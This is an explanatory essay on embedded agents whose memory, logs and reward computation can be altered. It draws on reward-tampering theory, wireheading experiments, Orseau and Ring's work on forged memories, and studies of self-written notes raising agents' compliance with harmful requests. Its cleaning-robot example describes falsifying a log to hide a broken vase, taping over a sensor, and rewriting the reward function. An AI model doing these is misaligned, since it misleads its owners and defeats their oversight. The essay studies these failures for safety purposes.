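# An agent's own memory, logs and reward computation as parts of the world it can change

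## The agent as a physical part of its world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on, so its actions can reach its own parts. Every real AI system is an embedded agent. The files it reads, the record of its actions, the program that scores it and the numbers that determine its behaviour are all stored on disks or chips that a command, physical tampering or a power cut could alter. The standard theory of rational choice mostly describes a dualistic agent, an idealised agent that sits outside its environment and is connected to it only by fixed input and output channels, so its actions cannot reach its own parts. An embedded agent can change its own parts, and some of these changes raise its score or alter its beliefs without getting the job done.

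### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. Nothing in the game can affect his brain, so he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible.

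Emmy is an agent inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so her memory can be changed or damaged like any other object. Because she can improve herself, she can also corrupt her own goals by accident.

It is also unclear what "choose" means for Emmy. Alexei compares what a function returns for different inputs, but Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the environment that contains her. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action A, then P(A) = 0. To work out what A would lead to by ordinary conditioning, she would have to compute P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), which is 0/0 and therefore undefined. Demski and Garrabrant survey this and related puzzles as open problems. For memories, logs and scores, the most important feature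 of Emmy is that she has parts she can access.

### Reinforcement learning and its ideal player

In reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a reward to maximise instead of instructions to follow. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number whose total over time the agent tries to maximise. The interaction history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has stored and observed to an action. The designer hopes that finishing the job will earn the highest total, but it may not. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish the intended reward function, the scoring rule the designer wanted, from the implemented reward function, the program that computes the reward the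 agent receives.

AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the ideal dualistic player of this game. At step k, with m as the last step, it picks the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the actions, would output exactly these observations o and rewards r on a universal computer U. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length, so shorter programs get more weight. The bracket adds up the future rewards. The alternating maxima and sums represent AIXI choosing the best action at every future step, averaging over the observations and rewards it might receive. No computer can run this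 calculation exactly, and AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nothing that happens in the environment overwrites AIXI's policy. AIXI resembles Alexei in this respect. The maximisation that picks the action in AIXI's formula is outside every program q, and no q can change an earlier entry in the history, so AIXI's memory and reasoning are incorruptible by construction.

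Dualism protects AIXI's computation from the environment, but AIXI's reward can still be corrupted because it arrives from the environment, as observations do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. They conclude that AIXI would try to seize the button, because controlling the signal yields more reward than working out what the programmers want.

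AIXI also has trouble modeling a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses cover the environments whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment may contain another agent that runs AIXI, the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter review variants that make the agent increasingly part of its environment, up to one in which it is only some bits on the environment's own tape.

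By convention, reinforcement learning treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the motors and sensors inside a robot's own casing. The reward computation also counts as environment, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to alter. For an embedded agent, whether it is beyond the agent's power depends on the engineering, and the convention does not guarantee it.

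### The rats and the word "wireheading"

Wireheading means raising one's own reward by interfering with the machinery that produces it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, trace the term to experiments in which an electrode stimulated "reward" directly in a rodent's brain. (The word "wirehead" itself comes from Larry Niven's science fiction of the late 1960s, which drew on the same experiments.)

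The psychologist James Olds made the discovery by accident. According to Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999), he went into a laboratory at McGill University one Sunday morning to check his equipment. He used a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current and noticed that it kept going back to where it had last received one. Olds later wrote that the electrode had missed the part of the mid-brain he was aiming for. In a later experiment, Olds starved a rat for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the current halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and stopped there every time, never reaching the food. Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

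When Olds gave a rat a lever that switched on the current, it pressed about once every five seconds. Rats stimulated in some regions of the hypothalamus later pressed as often as 2,000 times an hour. Critics suggested that the pressing was a kind of seizure, but Olds showed that rats learn a maze for the current much as hungry rats learn it for food. Everitt and colleagues repeat the familiar claim that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The claim about food is well supported, and *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of research on such stimulation, also reports that rats prefer the current to food and water. The claim about sleep needs qualifying, because when Olds cut the current, the first rat with a lever pressed it about seven more times and then went to sleep.

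One clear limit of the rats as a model for AI is that people implanted the electrode and wired up the lever for them. An AI agent that wireheads may have to find or create its own way to influence its reward.

### A cleaning robot and its parts

Majha and colleagues give the example of a cleaning agent that earns more reward the less dirt it observes and stores that reward in its own memory. If it can inspect and modify itself while it runs, it can look up the memory address where the reward is stored and write the highest value there. A somewhat more detailed example is a robot with seven parts within its reach. Its reward function deducts a point for every patch of dirt in the camera picture and adds the output of a reward model. The reward model is a second program, trained on the owner's past ratings to predict how the owner would rate a job.

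| Part | What it does | One edit the robot could make |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Takes pictures of the floor | Stick tape over the lens |
| Memory file | Holds notes that the robot reads before it chooses its next action | Change "kitchen: not done" to "kitchen: done" |
| Activity log | Holds a record of what the robot did, for the owner to read | Delete the line about the broken vase |
| Belief state | Summarises where the dirt probably is | Set the probability of dirt to zero in every room |
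| Reward function | Turns pictures and predicted ratings into a score | Rewrite it so that every picture earns the maximum |
| Reward model | Predicts the owner's rating | Turn a stored "bad" rating into "good" before the model next trains |
| Weights | Fix the robot's policy | Overwrite them with numbers that make it avoid the kitchen |

Three labels help to sort such edits. Changing the world means altering the state that the task is about, as when the robot sweeps and the floor gets cleaner. Changing the measurement means altering a reading, record or signal so that it no longer tracks that state, while the rule that interprets it stays the same. If tape covers the lens, for example, the picture shows no dirt and the unchanged reward function deducts nothing. Changing the measurer means altering the rule or mechanism that turns readings into a score, a belief or a choice, most plainly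 by rewriting the reward function.

For a robot that only sweeps and looks, the world and the measurement are easy to tell apart. The dirt is on the floor, and the picture is in the camera. Sweeping changes both, while tape over the lens changes only the picture. Anyone unsure whether the floor is clean can look at it directly.

The memory file is harder to classify. Suppose that on Monday the robot writes "kitchen: done" while the kitchen is still dirty. The record is false, so the robot has changed the measurement. On Tuesday it reads the line and skips the kitchen, so the edit has also helped keep the floor dirty. If the owner had also asked the robot to keep the list of chores tidy, the file would be part of the task, and crossing out a line would be housework, just as sweeping is. Whether an edit counts as changing the world or the measurement therefore depends on how the job is described.

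The third label, policy, is also affected, because a note can work as a rule. "Skip the kitchen on weekdays" is a line in a file, but adding it can have the same effect as changing the policy. Let the policy π choose an action from an observation o and a memory m. For any edit that turns m into m′, there is an altered policy π′ such that π′(o, m) = π(o, m′) for every o. Someone who only watches the robot cannot tell whether its note or its rule has changed.

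Majha and colleagues face a milder form of the problem when they separate the state of the world from the agent's observation of it. They call this a difficult modelling choice and loosely define the observation as whatever part of the world directly affects the sensors. That definition works for tape on a lens but gives little help with a file that the robot reads without using any sensor. The rules that researchers have proposed for assigning the labels need to handle that case too.

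### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. AI researchers have turned the remark into a law about proxies, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for when it is optimised hard enough. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes at least four ways this happens and illustrates them with basketball.

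Regressional Goodhart is the disappointment that comes from selecting on an imperfect proxy, because picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. In Garrabrant's example, the best basketball player is six foot three, and a random seven-footer is probably worse. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values at which the old correlation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at eight foot eleven, needed leg braces to walk. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party with different goals learns what the proxy is and manipulates it, as hopeful players do when they lie about their height.

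An agent that edits its own scoring seems to fit several of these types at once. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it could be extremal, since plans with extraordinary scores are disproportionately the ones that seize the scoring, or causal, since the intervention breaks the link between the score and the behaviour it was meant to reward. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, list a similar-sounding subtype of the causal kind, "metric manipulation", with the example of a teacher who changes the grades. Editing the scoring could also be read as adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses that term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, but does not expect any such manipulation in its own experiments because the models were too weak.

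The mathematics is awkward here because Manheim and Garrabrant represent the goal G and the metric M as maps from states of the system to numbers. Write x for the state of the floor and θ for the code of the robot's reward function, so that the score is R(x; θ). If a "state" means x alone, then M is R with θ held fixed, and a robot that replaces θ with θ′ has changed the metric rather than the state. The old relationship between G and M is intact, since the old program, though it no longer runs, would still grade the floor as well as it ever did.

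The alternative is to count the code as part of the state. M(x, θ) = R(x; θ) is then a single fixed map again, and the rewrite is a move to an unusual point in a larger state space, where M is very large and G is no better than before. "Extremal" and "causal" both describe that move fairly well. The four Goodhart types can therefore cover the edit, but sweeping the floor and rewriting the grader become the same kind of move. Unlike the labels "world" and "measurer", the name of the Goodhart type doesn't show which of them left the grading alone. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether wireheading is one of the four types, "or a fifth, or something all its own".

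### How to read a causal influence diagram

Researchers often use a causal influence diagram to study whether an agent has any reason to make a given edit, whatever the edit is called. The diagram is a graph of how decisions, outcomes and rewards can affect one another. In the version Everitt and colleagues use, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can causally influence another. Dotted arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides, and its policy may depend only on that information.

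An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to more reward. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward the agent observes. On the diagram, influencing a thing can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward.

For the robot, one such path is action → floor → picture → reward, and sweeping affects the reward through it. Putting tape on the lens uses a shorter path, action → picture → reward. If the owner keeps the log in a drawer and rates the robot's work by looking at the rooms, no path runs from the log to the reward, so the robot has no instrumental goal of falsifying the log. Once the owner starts to rate the work by reading the log, there is a path action → log → rating → reward model → reward, and deleting the line about the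 vase may increase the reward.

Everitt and colleagues add that if something affects reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative. This rule covers the robot's memory file as long as the reward function never reads it. The file matters because the robot consults it before the next job, and a false note would only send the robot to the wrong room. The rule doesn't cover Majha and colleagues' cleaner, because its reward is stored in memory, where a change can affect the score without any further decision by the cleaner.

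If these diagrams show no path, there is no instrumental goal, but a path doesn't guarantee one, because an arrow means only that one thing may influence another. For example, an owner might read the log every evening and give the same rating whatever is in it. The method is also still partly dualistic. It treats reward functions and sensors as ordinary nodes that the agent can affect, but it represents the decision as a square in which the agent selects its action freely. Majha and colleagues therefore call the agents they model this way "partially embedded". They also name as a limitation the assumption of objective action and observation channels, which Emmy doesn't have.

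## Memory that the environment can rewrite

The cleaning robot has little reason to put false notes in its own memory file, but a failing disk can scramble the file, or a visitor can edit it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could detect such changes. They took agents like AIXI, whose record of the past cannot be altered, and removed only that protection, so the environment could change the agent's memory but not its code. In their companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment can replace the code too.

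Orseau and Ring considered both accidents and attacks, and their examples include amnesia after a car crash and the memory erasure in *Men in Black*. In an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau added that a robot might lose its memory in a collision, and that advanced AI systems will probably face a "gigantic number" of attempts to crack and modify them.

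### The model

Instead of adding to an interaction history of its own, the agent in Orseau and Ring's model receives its entire next memory from the environment at each step:

$$a_t = \pi(m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = o_t = q(a_1 \dots a_t)_t$$

Here m is the memory, π is the policy, and q is the environment, a deterministic program that receives every action the agent has actually taken. The final subscript t selects the program's latest output. The memory starts empty, and the agent never writes to it directly, so the agent can influence what it will remember only by acting on the environment.

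An environment that doesn't alter the agent's memory returns the old contents plus one new action-observation pair at the end. Other environments can return anything. Orseau and Ring first consider agents that take whatever is in their memory to be their actual past. Four terms describe what such an agent might find there.

| Term | What it requires of the memory |
|---|---|
| True | It has one pair for every step so far, and each memory extends the one before it without changing anything |
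| Counterfeit | It is not true |
| Policy-consistent | Every recorded action is the one the agent's policy would choose, given the observations recorded before it |
| Watch-consistent | It has as many pairs as there have really been steps |

Whether a memory is "true" depends on the history of the file, so a true memory can still be wrong about the floor. If tape covers the robot's lens and the line "no dirt seen" is properly added to the memory at every step, the memory is still true. The definition also assumes that each new pair records the action the agent really took.

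The agent cannot directly check whether its memory is true, because it would have to compare it with earlier memories, which are gone. It can check policy-consistency by rerunning its policy on the recorded observations. It can check watch-consistency if it has a clock that the environment cannot alter.

### What an agent can prove about its past

Orseau and Ring's first theorem is that an agent can prove some memories counterfeit. Suppose the robot's policy is to sweep whenever it sees dirt, and its memory contains the line "saw dirt, drove to the garage". The robot would have swept, so the memory is false. This proof works only if the policy is deterministic and nobody has changed it since. A memory whose actions all match the policy may still be counterfeit.

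The second theorem shows, by a simple construction, that an environment can fake a long history of complicated behaviour. The environment lets the memory grow normally for, say, ten steps. It then deletes the latest five pairs, changes the last remaining observation, perhaps from "dirt" to "no dirt", and repeats the cycle.

The agent chose every action left in the memory after the observations that precede it. The altered observation comes last, so no recorded action depends on it yet, and the agent's next action responds to it. The memory therefore stays policy-consistent. The number of changes grows in proportion to time. After a thousand steps, the environment has made around ninety changes that the agent cannot detect, and the memory is about half as long as it should be.

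The environment can also use this construction to interrogate the agent. It gets the agent's response to "dirt", deletes the exchange, and then gets the agent's response to "no dirt". Orseau and Ring point out that this lets the environment extract more information from the agent than the agent can detect.

### Adding a reliable watch

An agent with a trustworthy clock could detect the false memory, because that memory would cover fewer steps than had passed. To avoid detection, the environment has to supply a false history of the full length, with the action the agent would have taken at each step. This is much harder because the agents in question are idealized and incomputable, while the environment is an ordinary program, so in general it cannot work out those actions. Whether the environment succeeds depends on whether the agent's behaviour eventually becomes simple enough for a program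 to predict.

Orseau and Ring consider three agents with different goals. They call their claims about these agents "statements" instead of theorems and support them by argument, because full proofs would need more formalism.

A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever the next observation is the one it thought most likely, and 0 otherwise. In an environment that always shows it 0, and in another that always shows it 1, the agent soon predicts perfectly, and from some step T onwards a program can compute its actions. Its actions before step T may be hard to compute, but there are finitely many of them, so a program can have them built in. A third environment can therefore show 0s for the first T steps and then, at every step, switch the agent's memory between a complete history of 0s and a complete history of 1s. Both histories have the right length and contain the right actions, so the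 environment can keep swapping the agent's whole past forever without failing either check.

A similar argument applies to a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI. In some environments it eventually stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. A designer could make it explore more, but to do well it must still spend an ever larger share of its time collecting known rewards. If a program can predict when it will do so, the environment can still forge the agent's memory.

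A knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that rule out possible environments as fast as possible. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can change this agent's memory more than finitely many times while passing both checks. If a program could reliably predict the agent's next action, there would be two environments that respond identically to that action but differently to some other one. The agent would never take the other action, so it would never learn which environment it was in. But Orseau had already proved that this agent learns to predict its environment, whatever it does. So no program can keep predicting the agent, which an environment would need to do to fill in the right actions.

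Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this argument. An environment might not need to predict anything if it could turn a real history into a different, equally consistent one by some mechanical rule, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. They can exclude that swap because the agent's first action is always the same, but they have not excluded every such rule.

The result is also limited to deterministic environments. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the early knowledge-seeking agent could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", a defect that a later version removed. Orseau also explained in the interview that knowledge, unlike reward, is hard to fake because an agent already knows any information it would plant for itself. That explanation assumes an intact memory, since an agent that has forgotten a fact can learn it again.

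### Encrypting the memory

Orseau and Ring argue that encrypting the agent's history would protect it, at best, only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory. Many environments do not, and a general guarantee would also have to hold in environments that already contain the encryption key.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the fully exposed agent's situation "seems hopeless" but considers it more realistic that an agent would have a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor change, and a much larger vulnerable one. The agent keeps keys for message authentication codes in the secure memory. Such a code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and producing the right tag for an altered message is practically impossible without the key. The agent can then detect tampering in the large memory, and protecting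 the small one becomes an instrumental goal.

A tag alone would not reveal that the environment had restored an older memory along with its old tag. The secure part would also need a counter, which is more or less Orseau and Ring's reliable watch. Hibbard's proposal is still slightly dualist, because it places a few bits of the agent outside the environment's reach. Engineers can get fairly close to this with special hardware. They are less likely to get there by hiding the memory in an obscure format, which Orseau thinks only delays an attacker.

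### Why a coin can beat any fixed plan

AIXI is deterministic, which is no disadvantage as long as the environment can't change its memory. In their third theorem, Orseau and Ring show that in some environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, every deterministic agent does much worse than one that acts at random.

Their example can be shown with two actions, heads and tails. On step 1, whatever the agent does, the environment gives it a reward of 0 and a memory we can call "blank". On step 2, the agent acts on the blank memory. Suppose it plays heads. The environment gives it the blank memory again. From then on, if the agent repeats its step-2 action, it gets another blank memory and a reward of 0, and if it plays the other action, it gets a reward of 1.

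A deterministic agent does the same thing whenever it has the same memory. This one played heads on a blank memory, and each heads leads to another blank memory, so it keeps playing heads. Its average reward is 0, as is every other deterministic agent's. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step plays tails half the time and averages 1/2. A deterministic agent with a memory of its own would do better than both, because it would notice that heads earned nothing, switch to tails, and collect 1 on every later step.

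For a larger number of actions |A|, the paper gives the random agent's average as 1/|A|. It should be 1 − 1/|A|, since the environment's rule leaves only one action unrewarded. The two figures are equal for two actions. With ten, the random agent averages 9/10 rather than 1/10, so the correction makes the theorem stronger.

The coin flip must be truly random. Ordinary software calculates "random" numbers from a stored number, and if that number is in the memory, restoring the memory also repeats the next flip. Orseau and Ring therefore define a stochastic agent as one whose choices no deterministic algorithm computes, so that two runs under identical conditions can turn out differently.

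*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) had already shown that choosing actions at random can help an agent that cannot tell which state it is in. Its example has two states that look identical to the agent. In the first, action A earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the second, where only action B earns R and moves it back. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always chooses A earns R at most once and then loses R on every later step, while an agent that chooses A or B with equal probability averages 0. Alternating between A and B would earn R on every step from the second onwards, but alternating requires memory.

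Hibbard compares the theorem to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who follows a fixed rule loses to anyone who can work out the rule. In Hibbard's software experiments, winning gave a player more memory for predicting its opponent. One player eventually took everything and the other never recovered, unless both played at random often enough. Orseau and Ring's environment doesn't need to work out the agent's rule, because it observes what the agent does with a certain memory and then gives the agent that memory again.

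*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the general rule: a single agent that forgets nothing never has a strict reason to randomise, but one with imperfect recall may have. The classic case is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein described in 1997. The driver wants to leave the road at the second of two identical junctions, but on reaching a junction cannot remember having passed one already. In the usual version, leaving at the first junction is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Someone who always leaves gets 0, and someone who always drives on gets 1. A driver who drives on with probability p can expect

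$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Maximising a polynomial like this one is more than a convenience of the example. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), decision problems with imperfect recall are in general equivalent to maximising polynomials over sets of probabilities.

### Not knowing the past or the time

All the agents so far trusted their memories. Orseau and Ring also try to define a modification-aware agent, which knows the environment may have written its memory and still acts as well as it can. Such an agent cannot be sure what it has seen or done, or even how many steps have passed. This makes it both forgetful and absent-minded in the terms of *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), which calls an agent forgetful if it cannot remember the outcome of an earlier decision and absent-minded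 if it cannot remember whether it has made a decision at all.

To decide what to do, the agent needs to estimate which environments are likely to have produced its current memory, m. This is fairly straightforward for an agent that only watches and never acts, because each possible environment then produces a fixed sequence of memories. Orseau and Ring treat the time step as unknown, give earlier steps more weight, and calculate the probability that the memory at that step is m. This probability is 1 for an environment that always outputs m. For an environment that runs through all possible memories without repetition, it is only the weight of the single step at which m appears. The weights must favour some steps over others, because equal weights over infinitely many steps could not add up to 1.

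Once the agent acts, the calculation threatens never to end. To choose an action now, the agent must work out what it will do next, when it has a new memory. But at that point it will not know what came before, so it must consider every earlier situation that could have led there, including what it would have done in each. AIXI escapes this regress because it knows its past. Orseau and Ring escape it by counting all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely:

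$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma} \cdot \frac{N_{q,t}(m)}{|A|^t}$$

Simpler environments have a larger weight w_q, as in AIXI. The fraction γ_t/Γ is the probability of being at step t, where Γ is the sum of all the γ's. N is the number of action sequences of length t after which environment q would output the memory m, so the last fraction is the probability that an agent acting at random would end up with m.

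Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, and the agent finds a memory consisting of twenty 1s. A "copycat" environment writes down exactly what the agent does, while a "printer" environment adds a 1 at every step whatever the agent does. The copycat would produce this memory only if the agent had played 1 twenty times, which has a probability of about one in a million if its actions are random. The printer would produce it every time, so the prior strongly favours the printer. If the memory is instead a random-looking string, the natural alternative to the copycat is an environment that always outputs that string. Its program has to contain the string, which lowers its probability by about as much as the random actions lower the copycat's, but the weighting towards early steps still makes the copycat less probable.

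This result is awkward because the copycat is the only one of these environments that gives the agent an accurate log of its own actions. Much of the trouble comes from treating past actions as random, since an agent that knew it tended to play 1 would not be surprised by twenty 1s in a row. Self-AIXI, one of the variants that Wyeth and Hutter review, has beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment, but it bases them on a history that it takes as given. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

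Two of their results are also in tension. The third theorem gives the agent a reason to act at random, but the first theorem's test for false memories requires the agent to recompute what it would have done. If it acts at random, it might have taken almost any recorded action, so it can at most notice that the record looks statistically odd. Orseau and Ring list this as an open question.

### A record that is also an input

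A memory is a record of the past and an input to the next choice. When the environment changes m to m′, the record becomes false, so the edit changes the measurement, in the terms introduced earlier. The policy that interprets the memory stays the same, but the agent's next action is π(m′) instead of π(m), so the edit can also change what the agent does. For a reward-seeking agent in this model, it can also change the score, because the agent reads its reward from the same output.

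A false memory can strongly affect a robot's choices. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, used a simulated task in which a robot picks up a block and later has to return it to the tray it came from. All the trays are empty by then, so the robot can identify the right one only from memory. Partway through, the researchers replaced that memory with one from a run in which the block had come from a different tray. With each of two control programs, the robot headed for the tray in the false memory in all 48 runs. When the researchers put back the robot's own memory instead, 48 of 48 runs succeeded with one program and 47 of 48 with the other.

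A false memory does not always have this effect. In a later stage of another task, swapping the memory changed the robot's exact movements in all 24 pairs of trials but never changed which tray it chose. In the block-returning task, a physical two-armed robot chose the tray its memory pointed to in only 6 of 32 runs. A false memory can make little difference if the policy uses it poorly.

The same experiments lend some support to Hibbard's idea of a small secure memory. When Zhang and colleagues wiped the memory during a block-swapping task, 6 of 36 runs succeeded. Restoring a protected copy of 4,096 bytes raised the number of successes to 20, compared with 26 when nobody interfered.

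Changing an agent's memory can have the same effect as changing its policy, but a false memory can only produce actions that the existing policy would take given some memory. If the robot's policy is never to enter the nursery, whatever its notes contain, a forged note can't make it go in, but a new policy could. This limit hardly restricts what false memories can make a general learner like AIXI do, since nearly everything it does depends on what it believes has happened so far. Orseau and Ring suggest that changing an advanced AI's memory might be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour. A more familiar way to do this is to edit the text files in which many language-model agents keep notes.

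Memory can also be in an agent's surroundings rather than in a file. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an "artifact" if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. A folded page corner, for example, saves a reader from having to remember the page number. In their experiments, simple learning agents had to find a goal on a grid. An agent that could see the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than an agent without the path did with 64. The agents learned to act on what they saw, without setting out to use the ground as memory.

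The cleaning robot could likewise use its wheel tracks in the dust to tell which rooms it has visited. If it sweeps the tracks away, it cleans the floor and erases that record, so the same action changes both the world and its memory.

### Edits the agent brings about

In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment writes every memory entry, so knowing who wrote an entry does not distinguish an attack on the agent from a result of the agent's own actions. A more useful test is whether the memory would have been different if the agent had acted differently. It always would have been in the copycat environment, and never in an environment that outputs the same memory forever.

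Many agents change their own memory as a normal part of the job. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling describe a cart that carries loads from one end of a track to the other but cannot see whether it is loaded. The cart can set and clear a single bit, which it receives as part of its input. It sets the bit when it unloads and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit and drives left, so one bit is enough to solve the task. Like the cleaning robot with its notes, the cart has no reason to set the bit wrongly.

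An agent can also cause an edit that it has no reason to want. The robot in Orseau's example may lose its memory because it drove into a wall, though driving into the wall was not a way of getting more reward.

The incentive changes if the reward depends on what is in the memory. This is true of Majha and colleagues' cleaner, whose reward is stored at an address it can overwrite, and of every reward-seeking agent in Orseau and Ring's model. Such an agent has a reason to steer the environment into writing a high-reward memory, whether or not that memory is accurate. Ring and Orseau's earlier "delusion box" similarly lets an agent choose its own observations.

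## Memory files and logs in today's AI agents

Agents built on language models often write their own memory, whereas in Orseau and Ring's model the environment writes it. A language model is a program that continues a text. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The model retains nothing between tasks, so developers have the agent save notes in a file, and a program copies the relevant ones into the model's input when the next task begins.

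Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

Here x is the new task, M(x) is the set of notes retrieved for it, and the square brackets join the two into one text. The weights are θ, and y is what the agent does. After each task, the agent writes a short summary of what happened and adds it to its memory M. The weights stay the same, but each new entry can change the agent's behaviour, just as "skip the kitchen on weekdays" changes what the cleaning robot does.

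Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that people can inspect and reverse an edit to a text file but cannot precisely undo a change to a model's weights (short of restoring a saved copy). Even a text edit is easy to reverse only if someone notices that it did harm.

### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable sequences of steps, called workflows, from a fixed set of past tasks and then leaves them unchanged. With ReasoningBank, the agent judges its own performance after each task and adds lessons from its successes and failures to memory. One entry from a household simulator is titled "Extra Steps May Not Harm Task Completion".

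The agents collected their notes only from harmless tasks. For Agent Workflow Memory, these were 812 tasks on simulated websites and 269 simulated household chores. The researchers measured what percentage of harmful requests from three benchmarks the agents carried out before and after they had the notes.

| Model | BrowserART (web browsing) | Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
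|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

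All 21 figures rose, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. BrowserART has only 100 requests, so Claude's rise of six points could be chance, but chance would not easily explain the whole table. With ReasoningBank, the rates rose early and stayed up. In the longest run, which had more than 800 steps, the rate for Qwen3-32B on Agent-SafetyBench went from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

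Longer inputs can make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the notes with an equally long elaboration of the agent's standing instructions. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests at the start, 51% with ReasoningBank's notes and 38% with this padding. The padding included extra constraints, so it was not fully neutral. It brought two of the five models below their starting rates on the household benchmark but none on BrowserART, which makes the BrowserART comparison cleaner.

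Three annotators examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the notes had shown the agent how to act, by describing either a general routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action that is dangerous only in certain settings, such as lighting a flame. In the remaining cases, which made up 18% to 39% of the household cases depending on the model, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so that it could complete a task it had previously failed for technical reasons. Part of the apparent loss of safety therefore seems to come from the agent's improved ability to complete tasks.

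The researchers also let agents collect notes from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. Notes about refusing the harmful tasks kept the rate down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The agents seem to have learned to act or refuse as their notes described, without learning well when each was appropriate.

### How a memory loses its warnings

Ordinary rules for saving and deleting entries can make an agent's memory less safe even when nobody has forged an entry, because an agent that keeps adding notes must eventually discard some. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), common methods let old entries fade or remove those below an importance threshold, and some systems learn which deletions improve performance.

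Lin and colleagues observe that a memory selected for task performance gradually loses its safety-critical entries. The cleaning robot shows why this could happen. The entry "Sweep from the walls inwards" helps it every day, while "Never mix bleach with the ammonia cleaner" may matter once a year, and its only effect then is to prevent an accident. A rule that keeps whatever contributed to finished jobs would credit the first entry daily and the second almost never.

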